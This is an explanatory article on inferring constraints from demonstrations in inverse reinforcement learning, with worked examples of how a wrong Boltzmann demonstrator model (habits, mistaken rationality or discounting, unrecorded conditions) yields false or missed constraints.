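# Inferring constraints from good behavior when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

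## How constraints are inferred from good behavior alone

Constraint inference is the task of working out which rules limit someone's behavior by watching what that person does. It belongs to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a field of machine learning that estimates the reward, a numerical score, behind observed behavior. Planning does the reverse, computing good behavior from a given reward. For many tasks, a reward alone is an awkward way to describe what people do. A driver wants to arrive soon but also keeps to the speed limit and does not hit pedestrians, which is simpler to describe as one goal with some prohibitions than as a single elaborate score. Engineers would like machines to learn the prohibitions from people who already respect them, because nobody has written them all down and recording violations can mean letting somebody get hurt.

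Suppose a camera films people crossing a room from the door to a desk. The shortest path runs straight across the floor, but everyone walks around the same patch in the middle. Most observers would conclude that the patch is off limits, perhaps because of a hole or wet paint. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm and tested it on volunteers walking around an obstacle.

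The film contains no fall and no warning sign, so the only evidence of a rule against stepping on the patch is that nobody did. Nobody walked along the far wall either, but observers don't conclude that it is off limits, because nobody on the way to the desk had a reason to go there. To infer a rule about the patch, an observer therefore needs a belief about where the walkers would have gone without one, and that belief has to come from somewhere other than the film.

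### States, rewards and constraints

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the cells of the floor), the actions available in each state (steps to neighboring cells), the probabilities of reaching each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behavior the learner observes. A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as one walk from door to desk. Its total reward is

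R(ξ) = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ),

where t counts the steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. At γ = 1, all steps count equally.

A constraint is a set of states, actions or features that the demonstrator must never enter or use. A feature is a property that several states or actions can share, such as the floor being wet. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general-purpose model of a car, which might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On one road, the law forbids speeds above 100 km/h, and one car's engine cannot manage more than 4 m/s². They count both limits as constraints, so their definition covers legal rules as well as physical limits.

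The nominal reward is the reward the learner assumes the demonstrator pursues, apart from the unknown constraints. It can be generic, such as "reach the goal quickly", or the learner can estimate it from behavior recorded before the constraint existed. Constraint inference usually takes this reward as given because it is hard to tell from behavior whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward, or doing both (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*). For example, a walker might take the same path around the patch because they dislike it or because they aren't allowed to step on it.

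### Why positive data cannot settle the matter

Positive data are demonstrations that all respect the constraints, with no labelled violations among them. Such data can rule out a candidate constraint but cannot prove one. If a walker who obeys the constraints crosses a cell, that cell must be allowed, but a cell that no walker crosses could be either allowed or forbidden, however many walkers are observed. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason, and illustrate it with three different forbidden regions that each explain the same curved path.

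Choosing whichever constraint fits the data best makes the problem worse. Suppose the learner scores a set of constraints by how probable it makes the observed trajectories. Forbidding a cell that nobody visited rules out some trajectories that did not occur and shifts their probability to the rest, including those that did occur, so the score can only rise or stay the same. Scobee and Sastry conclude that if any set of state-action pairs may serve as a constraint, the best fit is always to forbid everything absent from the demonstrations. A robot that learned this from ten walks could only retrace pieces of those walks.

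Part of the remedy is to limit the set of candidate constraints. Scobee and Sastry consider a library of plausible constraints drawn from knowledge of the system, and a penalty on the size of the constraint set. The penalty is hard to apply because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. They settle on single states, single actions and single features as candidates, which the algorithm adds one at a time. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous motion, such as a swinging pendulum. It recommends candidate regions of equal size, because a larger region intercepts more trajectories and so explains away more of the demonstrator's imperfect behavior.

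The learner still has to rank the candidates on the short list. The patch and a cell by the far wall are both single cells that nobody entered. To prefer one over the other, the learner needs a demonstrator model, which is an assumption about how reward and constraints together produce behavior.

### The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

Nearly all of this work starts from the same demonstrator model. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value. Applied to whole trajectories in a deterministic environment, where each action has one certain result, this gives

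P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(βR(ξ)) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β, the inverse temperature, expresses how closely the demonstrator optimizes. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows without limit the demonstrator always takes a best one.

The formula came to constraint inference from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). Ziebart and colleagues wanted to learn the route preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, so they looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average features (such as miles of highway and number of left turns) matched those of the recorded trips. Many distributions match, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. The formula's exponential form follows from that choice.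 The formula therefore came from a principle for choosing among distributions that fit the data, though Ziebart and colleagues did test it on withheld trips, where it predicted routes better than the rival models they tried.

A modeller who assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator must still decide whether it chooses among whole routes or at each junction. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first stretch. If the demonstrator chooses among whole routes, each has probability 1/3. If it chooses at each junction, the route that branches off alone has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. The methods below that work in deterministic environments assume a choice among whole routes.

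The rest of this section uses one example. The walkers have three routes to the desk: straight across the patch (10 metres), around it by the left aisle (11 metres) or by the right aisle (12 metres). The nominal reward is minus the length in metres, without discounting, and β is 1. The exponentials of the rewards are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 0.14, so under the model 66.5% of walkers cross the patch, 24.5% take the left aisle and 9% take the right aisle.

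### The maximum-likelihood derivation

Scobee and Sastry look for the constraint that is most probable given the demonstrations. If all candidates are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule reduces this to the easier problem of finding the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Imposing a constraint C gives probability zero to every trajectory that breaks it. The others keep their exponentials, but the normalizing sum now runs only over what C permits:

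Z(C) = Σ exp(βR(ξ)), summed over the trajectories that respect C.

For N independent demonstrations ξ₁, …, ξ_N that all respect C, the probability of the whole set is

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(βR(ξ₁)) × … × exp(βR(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ,

and if even one demonstration breaks C, the probability is zero. The numerator contains only the observed trajectories and their rewards. Nothing in it depends on C. Among the constraints that no demonstration violates, the most likely one is therefore simply the one with the smallest Z(C).

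Stocking and colleagues give the cleanest form of the last step. Let p be the probability, by the learner's model, that a demonstrator not subject to the candidate constraint enters the region at some point along a trajectory. Imposing the constraint removes exactly that share of the sum:

Z(with the constraint) = Z(without it) × (1 − p).

Z is smallest when p is largest, so the best constraint removes the most expected probability without excluding any demonstration. Of the places that no demonstration visits, the learner forbids the one that people were most likely to visit under its model.

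In the example, if all the walkers take the aisles, the patch has p = 0.665, and forbidding it multiplies the probability of every observed walk by 1/0.335, or about 3. A cell by the far wall might have p = 0.0001, so forbidding it changes almost nothing. This formalizes the intuition about the film. The size of the increase depends only on p, which comes entirely from the nominal reward and the demonstrator model. The demonstrations only determine which candidates remain eligible.

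However, if even one walker cuts across the wet paint, the patch is permanently ruled out as a possible constraint, no matter how many others went around it. Scobee and Sastry name this as a limitation, since failures are not always separated out in real recordings.

### The greedy algorithm

One single-cell constraint rarely explains everything, so the algorithm builds up a set:

1. Start with no constraints and compute the Boltzmann distribution over trajectories.
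2. For each candidate that no demonstration touches, compute p, the share of trajectories expected to touch it at least once. (Counting visits instead would overstate p for cells that one trajectory crosses several times, so Scobee and Sastry modify Ziebart's procedure to count trajectories.)
3. Take the candidate with the largest p. If adding it would improve the model's match to the data by no more than a fixed threshold, stop.
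4. Otherwise add it, recompute the distribution under the enlarged set, and return to step 2.

Finding the best combination of candidates is a version of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a few sets that together cover as much as possible. Solving it exactly is intractable in general, but the greedy shortcut has a guarantee. After i rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i candidates would have removed. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and never falls below about 63%. The bound applies to probability under the learner's own model and does not ensure that any of the chosen constraints is real.

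### What the stopping rule amounts to

The threshold in step 3 is what keeps the algorithm from forbidding every unvisited cell, so it deserves a closer look. Scobee and Sastry measure the match between model and data by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P_D(ξ) ln( P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ) ),

where P_D(ξ) is the fraction of demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ and P_C(ξ) is the model's probability for it under the constraints C. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. They prefer it to the raw probability of the data because the raw probability shrinks with every extra demonstration, which makes a fixed cutoff meaningless.

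Scobee and Sastry do not work out which candidates pass this test, but the answer takes only a few lines. Substitute the Boltzmann formula for P_C(ξ), and D splits into three parts:

D = Σ P_D(ξ) ln P_D(ξ) − β × (average reward of the demonstrations) + ln Z(C).

Only the last part depends on the constraints. Adding a candidate with expected mass p changes Z(C) to Z(C)(1 − p), so the divergence falls by

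ln Z(C) − ln( Z(C)(1 − p) ) = −ln(1 − p).

Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 after trying several values in a simulated grid. Their algorithm accepts a constraint when −ln(1 − p) exceeds 0.1, where p is the fraction of trajectories that would include the candidate under the current model. It therefore forbids any unvisited candidate for which p exceeds 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

The number of demonstrations no longer appears in the rule. If a region has p = 10%, a demonstrator who is free to enter it will still miss it on nine walks out of ten, so a single walk that misses it is almost no evidence of a prohibition. Yet the rule forbids the region after that one walk. A hundred walks would all miss the region by chance with a probability of only about 3 in 100,000, but the rule gives the same verdict as it did after one. If p = 5%, the rule would never forbid the region, even after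 a thousand walks had missed it, which would be practically impossible by luck. The threshold sets a minimum for how much a constraint must affect the predicted behavior, regardless of how strong the evidence is. More demonstrations help only indirectly, by touching more of the permitted candidates and so clearing them.

Because the algorithm uses its current model to choose each constraint, forbidding one route can lead it to forbid another. In the three-route example, if there are two demonstrations and both use the left aisle, the algorithm first forbids the patch, with p = 66.5%. The right aisle starts at 9%, just under the threshold. Once the patch is forbidden, the remaining probability is shared between the two aisles, and the right one rises to 26.9%. Its gain is now 0.31, so the algorithm forbids it as well. If the right aisle is in fact open, this is a false constraint, meaning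 the learner concludes that something permitted is forbidden. Two walkers who avoid the patch but are free to use either aisle would both choose the left one 53% of the time. The demonstrator model is correct in this example. The error occurs because there are only two demonstrations and the algorithm's rule doesn't account for how few there are.

The opposite error is a missed constraint, something forbidden that the learner treats as permitted but unlikely. In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, the true rules banned a diagonal step that leads away from the goal. The algorithm never found this ban because its model of the demonstrator already gave that step a low probability. Often this does little harm, since the learner would avoid the step for the same reason as the demonstrator, but it can matter once the goal moves.

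The greedy search with a threshold is still in use. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a mixed group of demonstrators who have different preferences but share the same constraints. The threshold is on the gain in log-likelihood of the whole dataset. For a single type of demonstrator, this gain is −N ln(1 − p), so the minimum p needed to accept a constraint now falls as demonstrations accumulate. With 20 trajectories, a threshold of 0.1 would accept any unvisited candidate with p above about 0.5%. However large the dataset, a constraint meets this threshold if it makes the data only about 1.1 times as probable. In a test on a six-by-six grid with 20 trajectories, the method found the forbidden water cells but also forbade several ordinary cells that no demonstrator had visited. Shah and colleagues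 attribute this to the limited coverage of the demonstrations.

### Later methods with the same demonstrator

Most of the work that followed relaxed some other part of the method and kept the demonstrator as it was.

The first assumption that later work dropped was that the environment is deterministic. Someone walking on ice chooses each step before knowing whether they will slip, but a formula that weights whole trajectories by their reward ignores this order of events. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaced that formula with maximum causal entropy, which lets each choice depend only on what has already happened. The demonstrator is now Boltzmann-rational over actions, weighing each by its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. A rule never to enter a state makes little sense when anyone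 may slip into it, so the paper also introduced chance constraints, which cap the probability that an action leads into a forbidden state. The learner has to estimate this cap too. McPherson and colleagues prove that a tighter cap never lowers the likelihood, so their algorithm picks the tightest one that the demonstrations allow and, as in the deterministic setting, tends to forbid as much as possible.

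Another restriction was the need to list candidate constraints one by one, which is unworkable for a robot with continuous joint angles. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network that assigns each state-action pair a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training raises the number for what the demonstrators did and lowers it for what a reward-seeking policy does under the current constraints, until the two kinds of behavior match. The objective is still the Boltzmann likelihood, but a penalty that pushes the network toward allowing state-action pairs replaces the greedy threshold. As with the threshold, somebody has to choose the penalty's weight. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined the two extensions, using the causal-entropy objective to learn a cost function from constraint-abiding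 demonstrators.

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) soften the constraints themselves in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*. They learn a penalty and subtract it from the nominal reward, which makes a violation improbable instead of impossible under the exponential formula. In a new situation, a penalty can lead to different behavior than a ban. In an example from Liu and colleagues, with numbers added here, a short route through some state earns 10, a detour earns 9, and the demonstrator always takes the detour. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of 1.5 explains this. If the detour's reward later drops to 8, the ban still rules out the short route, but with the penalty the short route is worth 8.5 and an optimal agent takes it.

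Gaurav and colleagues use "soft" differently, to mean that the constraint holds on average, as in "use no more than three units of energy per trip, averaged over trips". They also don't use the Boltzmann likelihood. Their procedure alternates between finding the best policy under the current constraint and raising the cost of that policy while keeping the demonstrations within the limit. It assumes an optimal or near-optimal demonstrator, which is still an assumption about what the person would have done without the constraint. A separate family of methods makes the same kind of assumption and infers constraints from the mathematical conditions that a locally optimal trajectory must satisfy. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) combines the two approaches.

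At the end of their paper, McPherson and colleagues suggested that human experts who face uncertain outcomes might be better modelled as risk-sensitive, or by prospect theory, a psychological account in which people misjudge probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. If so, there is misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed demonstrator model and how the demonstrator really behaves. The p in every formula above is then the wrong number, and the quantity that matters is q, the probability that a real demonstrator, free of the constraint, would have entered the region.

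## How a wrong demonstrator model creates false constraints and hides real ones

The learner infers a constraint from a gap between where its model predicts people will go and where they actually go. Either a ban or an error in the model can explain the gap, but the likelihood formula has no term for model error. How much this distorts the inference depends on how far p, the learner's estimate of the probability that someone visits a region, is from q, the real probability. The examples of commuters, shoppers and couriers below are invented, and their numbers are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the cited papers.

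### Two errors from two probabilities

When N demonstrations all stay out of a region, the evidence for a ban is the amount by which it raises their log-likelihood:

evidence = −N ln(1 − p).

Evidence for the constraint is measured in nats. Each nat multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so seven nats multiply the odds by about 1,100. The real chance that N free demonstrators all stay out is (1 − q)ᴺ, which does not depend on p.

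With p = 0.3 and 20 demonstrations, the evidence for the constraint is 7.1 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 1,250. A learner that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the constraint would now assign it a probability slightly above one half. That conclusion is reasonable if q is also 0.3, because unconstrained demonstrators would stay out 20 times in a row only 0.08% of the time. If q is 0.01, they would produce the same recordings 82% of the time, and an observer who knew q would have multiplied the odds by only 1.2.

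A correct model comes with some protection. When p equals q, a false constraint gathers odds of k to 1 with a probability of at most 1/k, so evidence of 100 to 1 misleads no more than once in a hundred times. With a wrong p, the probability is roughly k⁻ʳ, where

r = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

This follows from counting the avoiding walks needed to reach odds of k to 1 and calculating how often free demonstrators would produce that many. When p and q are both small, r is close to q/p. For p = 0.3 and q = 0.01, r is 0.028. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 then takes thirteen avoiding walks, and a false constraint reaches those odds about 88% of the time.

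More data make this error worse until somebody enters the region, which takes 1/q walks on average, or about a hundred at q = 0.01. Each walk before then adds the same amount of evidence for the false constraint. If the first visit comes on the hundredth walk, the previous 99 will have raised the odds of the constraint by a factor of about two quadrillion, and the hundredth will reduce its probability to zero. If q = 0, nobody ever enters the region and the evidence grows without limit.

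Simulations show the opposite trend when the demonstrator matches the model. Scobee and Sastry found that false constraints on their grid became rarer with more demonstrations. Shah and colleagues found the highest rate of false constraints with a single trajectory, and a lower, stable rate with more. The simulated demonstrators in both papers follow maximum-entropy policies, so q is close to p, and the demonstrations soon visit any permitted region with a large p.

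If the learner infers penalties instead of bans, as in Glazier and colleagues' work, a single visit no longer refutes a false constraint. Suppose the learner applies the penalty once per walk, with β = 1. At p = 0.3 and q = 0.01, the best-fitting penalty is about 3.7 units of reward, which lowers the model's predicted rate from 30% to the observed 1%. This penalty accurately describes what these people like, but it is false as an estimate of a rule that also binds others, and more of the same data will confirm it rather than correct it.

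The opposite mismatch, with p below q, hides real constraints. With the two numbers swapped, p is 0.01 and q is 0.3. If the region is truly off limits, twenty walks that avoid it provide 7.1 nats of evidence for the constraint when calculated with q, but the learner uses p and counts only 0.2. Under Scobee and Sastry's fixed threshold, the learner would miss the constraint no matter how many walks it saw. When q is above zero, a visit to the region will eventually expose a false constraint, but no similar event can expose a missed one because positive data contain no violations.

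### A habit that looks like two bans

A commuter walks from the station to her office every morning. She can cut through a courtyard (4 minutes), take the high street (5 minutes) or follow the canal (6 minutes). The nominal reward is minus the number of minutes, and β is 1. The Boltzmann probabilities depend only on the differences between the times, so they are the same as for the three routes across the room: 66.5% for the courtyard, 24.5% for the high street and 9.0% for the canal.

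All three routes are open. The commuter always takes the canal because she went that way on her first day and has never reconsidered. For the courtyard, p is 0.665 and q is 0, so each morning adds −ln(0.335), or 1.09 nats, to the evidence for a ban. After ten mornings, the odds of a ban have risen by a factor of about 57,000. The recordings would be the same if she didn't know the courtyard existed or disliked the pigeons there.

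The evidence that the high street is forbidden starts at 0.28 nats per morning. The greedy algorithm then forbids the courtyard by mistake and divides its 66.5% probability among the other routes in proportion to their own probabilities. This raises the high street's probability from 24.5% to 73.1% and the evidence for forbidding it to 1.31 nats per morning, which is more than the evidence for forbidding the courtyard.

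Forbidding a region with probability p multiplies the model's probability of every route that avoids the region by 1/(1 − p). Forbidding the courtyard roughly triples these probabilities, so Scobee and Sastry's threshold then forbids unused routes with an original probability as low as 3.2%, down from 9.5%.

In the room with two aisles, a few more walks would probably have stopped a similar chain, because free walkers eventually use the other aisle. Observing the commuter for an eleventh morning doesn't help, because it looks just like the first ten.

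With both bans in place, the canal is the only route left, and the model predicts it with probability 1. The divergence between model and data has fallen from 2.41 nats to zero, so the learner would get a perfect score if judged by how well it predicts the commuter. Gaurav and colleagues hypothesize that suboptimal demonstrations would lead their own method to alternative constraints that make the demonstrations optimal. The commuter's false constraints have the same effect, since the canal is the fastest way to work once the other two routes are closed. A delivery robot that inherited these constraints would also follow the canal, and if the towpath flooded, it would have no permitted route.

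Shah and colleagues point out that forbidding unvisited states on optimal paths does the most to raise the likelihood of the demonstrations. When the demonstrator is biased, the learner is therefore most confident in false constraints that block the best routes, and these reduce reward the most when obeyed.

Methods that assume a locally optimal demonstrator have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues use a learned model of the system to generate variations on each demonstration that would earn more reward. They treat these variations as synthetic examples of forbidden behavior, reasoning that the demonstrator would otherwise have preferred them. Because the variations stay close to the demonstration, they might never include the courtyard, which is a different route altogether. But if the commuter walks in a lazy curve along the towpath, a straighter line beside her would earn more reward,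 and the method would count that line as evidence of an obstacle.

Forbidding a region can also hide a real constraint. It makes rival routes more probable but makes visits less probable in places that people reach mainly through that region, so a lack of visits there is weaker evidence of a constraint. Scobee and Sastry's test with 16 volunteers seems to show both missed and false constraints. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor but marked only some of its cells, because forbidding those cells already made visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three cells that the obstacle did not cover. Scobee and Sastry write that a lower threshold would find more of the obstacle but could also add more false cells. It is unclear from their results whether the algorithm marked the three cells because there were too few walks or because people walked differently than the model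 assumes.

Such errors can occur even when the model is correct. McPherson and colleagues gave their version of the algorithm 100 demonstrations from a simulated agent that behaved exactly as the model assumed. The gains dropped off after the fourth constraint. The fifth was still real, but the sixth was false and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered.

Some mistakes in the model do little harm. Shah and colleagues pooled trajectories from demonstrators who prefer walking on grass and demonstrators who prefer rocks, then fitted the pool twice, once with two types of preference and once with only one. Over 50 repetitions, an average of 86.9% of the inferred constraints were real with two types and 85.7% with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between repetitions. This is probably because each group visits permitted cells that the other ignores, which keeps those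 cells from being mistaken for constraints. A wrong p matters less when demonstrators have different biases. Filming everyone at the commuter's office would not help if they had all learned the canal route from the same colleague.

### Assuming the wrong β

Now suppose the canal path is off limits and commuters otherwise behave as the model with β = 1 predicts, using the courtyard and the high street. Each morning without anyone on the canal adds −ln(1 − 0.090), or 0.094 nats, of evidence for the constraint, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes 32 mornings. If the learner assumes β = 3 instead, its probability for the canal falls to 0.0024, each morning adds only about 0.0024 nats, and the same odds take about 1,270 mornings. Overestimating β hides the constraint because a commuter who optimized that closely would rarely take the longer canal path even if it were allowed, so the learner gains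 little evidence from seeing no one there.

Other routes can show the opposite effect. Under the Boltzmann formula, the derivative of ln p with respect to β is the average reward of the walks through the region minus the average reward of all walks. So as the assumed β increases, p rises for regions on better-than-average routes and falls for the rest. The table gives the evidence for a ban on each route, in nats per demonstration, if nobody uses it.

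| Assumed β | Courtyard (4 minutes) | High street (5 minutes) | Canal (6 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.28 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.048 | 0.0024 |

A single wrong value of β can produce both errors. At β = 3, the learner can hardly detect a real ban on the canal, while the habitual canal walker provides 3.00 nats of evidence each morning for a false ban on the courtyard, nearly three times as much as before.

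Tuning the threshold does not help. Shah and colleagues describe setting it as a balance, since a high one misses real walls and a low one turns tiles that people merely disliked into walls. But even at β = 1, the false ban on the courtyard scores 1.09 and the real ban on the canal scores 0.094, so any threshold low enough to catch the real ban also lets in the false one.

Research on inferring rewards suggests that it is safer to guess β, the demonstrator's assumed rationality, too low than too high. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compared a default β of 1 with a β fitted to each simulated demonstrator. Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it when the demonstrator was very noisy, because the learner took mistakes for preferences. The paper explains this partly with a short proof that if the demonstrator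 is optimal, the true reward is a best fit to the data at any assumed β.

In constraint inference, guessing β too low can create false constraints. Suppose there are no bans and the commuters are perfect optimizers, so every one of them cuts through the courtyard. A learner that assumes β = 1 predicts that a quarter of them will take the high street. Since none do, forbidding the street raises the log-likelihood by 0.28 nats per demonstration, which exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm forbids it. The canal's predicted share then rises from 9.0% to 11.9%. Forbidding the canal would now gain 0.127 nats, so the algorithm forbids that as well. Because q is zero for both routes, more data will only strengthen these two false constraints.

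Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work typically either left β out, which sets it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb. Scobee and Sastry fold β into the reward, so its value depends on the reward's units. In the room with the patch, where the reward was minus the length in metres, measuring the same routes in feet would raise β from 1 to 3.28. In their test with volunteers, they avoided this problem by first learning the reward from people who crossed the floor without the obstacle.

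### Short-sighted demonstrators

A myopic demonstrator discounts future reward more steeply than the learner assumes. Suppose a shopper can reach a kiosk in 1 step for a reward of 1, or a market in 10 steps for a reward of 10. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95, but the shopper's is 0.6, and β is 5. The table gives each reward after discounting.

| | Kiosk | Market | Probability of choosing the market |
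|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's model (γ = 0.95) | 0.95 | 5.99 | almost exactly 1 |
| Shopper (γ = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

By the learner's values, the market is better than the kiosk by 5.04. Multiplying by β gives a gap of 25.2 in the exponent, so under the model the shopper would choose the kiosk about once in 87 billion trips. A single trip to the kiosk is therefore 25 nats of evidence that something blocks the road to the market. The shopper actually goes to the kiosk 94% of the time, and the probability that ten trips in a row all avoid the market road is 0.52.

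How much error in the discount factor a learner can tolerate depends on the options. The shopper is indifferent at a discount factor of about 0.77. At 0.9, the shopper practically always chooses the market, so a learner that assumes 0.95 makes no noticeable mistake. At 0.8, the shopper chooses the market 80% of the time, so the learner has a one-in-five chance of inferring a false constraint after the first trip, but later trips will soon correct it. At 0.7, the shopper chooses the market only 11% of the time. In this example, small errors are harmless until they reverse a preference, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that many demonstrator models used to infer rewards are not robust to even arbitrarily small errors in the discount factor.

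Myopia can also hide a real constraint. Suppose the kiosk is off limits and the road to the market is open. The shopper now goes to the market every time, as the learner already expected, so the learner gets almost no evidence that the kiosk is banned. A learner that accounted for the myopia would get 2.8 nats of evidence from each trip, because without a ban such an impatient shopper would stop at the kiosk 94% of the time. Missing the constraint does no harm while the market is open, but when the market closes, a robot that learned from these trips will go to the kiosk.

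Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated a similar choice for a learner that infers rewards. Their agents could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a more distant goal worth more. Demonstrators that discounted more steeply preferred the waypoint more strongly, which made the learner's estimate of the goal's value less accurate. A reward learner can fit this behavior despite its wrong demonstrator model by assigning the goal a lower value. When the nominal reward is fixed, constraint inference can change only its estimate of where people are allowed to go.

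Fitting β to the demonstrator is a partial remedy. Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by observing simulated demonstrators on tasks with known rewards. This improved reward inference for myopic demonstrators, but the learner often still did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. It did not help with optimistic demonstrators, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes.

The remedy can fall short, as the shopper example shows. When both roads are known to be open, the shopper chooses the kiosk 94% of the time. With the learner's discount factor, no positive β makes the kiosk the more likely choice, so the best fit is β = 0, which makes both choices equally likely. This lowers p from nearly 1 to 0.5, and the evidence per trip from 25 nats to 0.69. But ten kiosk trips in a row, which happen about half the time, still give odds of about 1,000 to 1 for a ban that does not exist.

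### Demonstrations made under other conditions

A learner can know exactly how people behave in every situation and still get p wrong if it is mistaken about which situations it has recorded. Suppose couriers enter a building by a north door, next to a loading bay, or by a south door at the other end. With no rule against crossing the bay, 90% of those who enter from the north cross it, as do 2% of those who enter from the south. The learner knows both figures and assumes that half the couriers use each door, so p is 0.46. But the north door was locked during the week of filming, so every recording starts at the south door and q is 0.02.

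The probability that twenty couriers from the south all stay out of the bay is 0.67. When they do, the learner calculates 12.3 nats of evidence, or odds of about 225,000 to 1, for a constraint that does not exist.

When the recordings show the starting points, a user can correct this error by calculating p from the starts that occurred. The 20 recordings then provide 0.4 nats of evidence, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm takes the distribution of starting states as an input, so a user can supply the observed one. Other differences may not appear in the recordings. Couriers might avoid the bay because they were all pushing trolleys that week, or because it was raining and the bay has no roof, and a recording of positions alone would not show the trolleys or the rain.

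The mismatch can also hide a real constraint. If the bay really is off limits and all the couriers start in the north, but the learner assumes they start in the south, then p is 0.02 and q is 0.90. Each detour around the bay provides 2.3 nats of evidence for the constraint, but the learner counts only 0.02 and misses it.

Positive data often come from discarding failed recordings, which can make the demonstrators look more careful than they are. Suppose people on a slippery floor choose equally often between two actions, one of which makes them slide into a forbidden area half of the time. Once the failures are removed, the risky action makes up only a third of the remaining choices. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry correct for this by scaling down each action's expected frequency according to its chance of ending in a violation. Without the correction, the learner overestimates how often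 the remaining recordings should reach places beyond the risky action.

With real data, several of these mismatches may be present at once, and q is usually unknown. Gaurav and colleagues applied their method and two others to about 100 car trajectories from German highways. All three inferred that a driver must stay roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds behind the car in front. Nobody knows the true constraint in these data, so the result can't be checked against it. The gap might reflect a rule the drivers followed, a preference for comfort, or roads empty enough that nobody needed to drive closer.

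The table below lists the worked examples. In the rows for missed constraints, the region is truly off limits, and q is what the demonstrators would do if it were allowed.

| Mismatch | Region nobody enters | p | q | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, or ignorance of a route | Courtyard | 0.67 | 0 | False constraint |
| The same habit, after the false ban on the courtyard | High street | 0.73 | 0 | False constraint |
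| β too high | Canal | 0.002 | 0.09 | Missed constraint |
| β too low | High street | 0.24 | 0 | False constraint |
| Myopia | Road to the distant market | almost 1 | 0.06 | False constraint |
| Myopia | Nearby kiosk | almost 0 | 0.94 | Missed constraint |
| Starts farther from the region than assumed | Loading bay | 0.46 | 0.02 | False constraint |
| Starts nearer to the region than assumed | Loading bay | 0.02 | 0.90 | Missed constraint |

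## The case that the Boltzmann model is close enough

The commuter and the shopper are extreme cases because the learner's p is far from the real q. Smaller gaps do less harm. Suppose the learner expects 66.5% of free walkers to cross the patch in the middle of the floor, but only 50% do. Five walks around the patch raise the odds of a ban by a factor of about 240. Free walkers would produce five such walks in a row 3% of the time, about seven times as often as the 0.4% expected if the model were correct. The wrong model therefore makes a mistaken ban more likely, but the mistake doesn't last, because half of all later walkers will cross the patch and show that it isn't banned.

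The Boltzmann model may be good enough if people's behavior is fairly close to it and if errors in the inferred constraints grow slowly as behavior departs from it. A few experiments on inferring constraints bear on this, but most of the evidence comes from research on inferring rewards, which relies on the same demonstrator model.

### Tests of constraint inference

Scobee and Sastry ran their simulated test on a 9-by-9 grid. An agent started in the bottom-left corner, headed for the bottom-right corner and could step to any of the eight neighboring cells. Its reward was minus the distance covered. Some cells had a green or blue feature, and the hidden rules included bans on features, actions and states. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm picked out a banned feature first, then a banned action, then banned states. It missed the diagonal step described earlier, but everything it marked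 was a real constraint.

They then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging each result over ten fresh sets of demonstrations. More demonstrations reduced the share of false constraints, and a looser threshold increased it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very loose threshold, the model matched the data almost perfectly even though many of its constraints were false.

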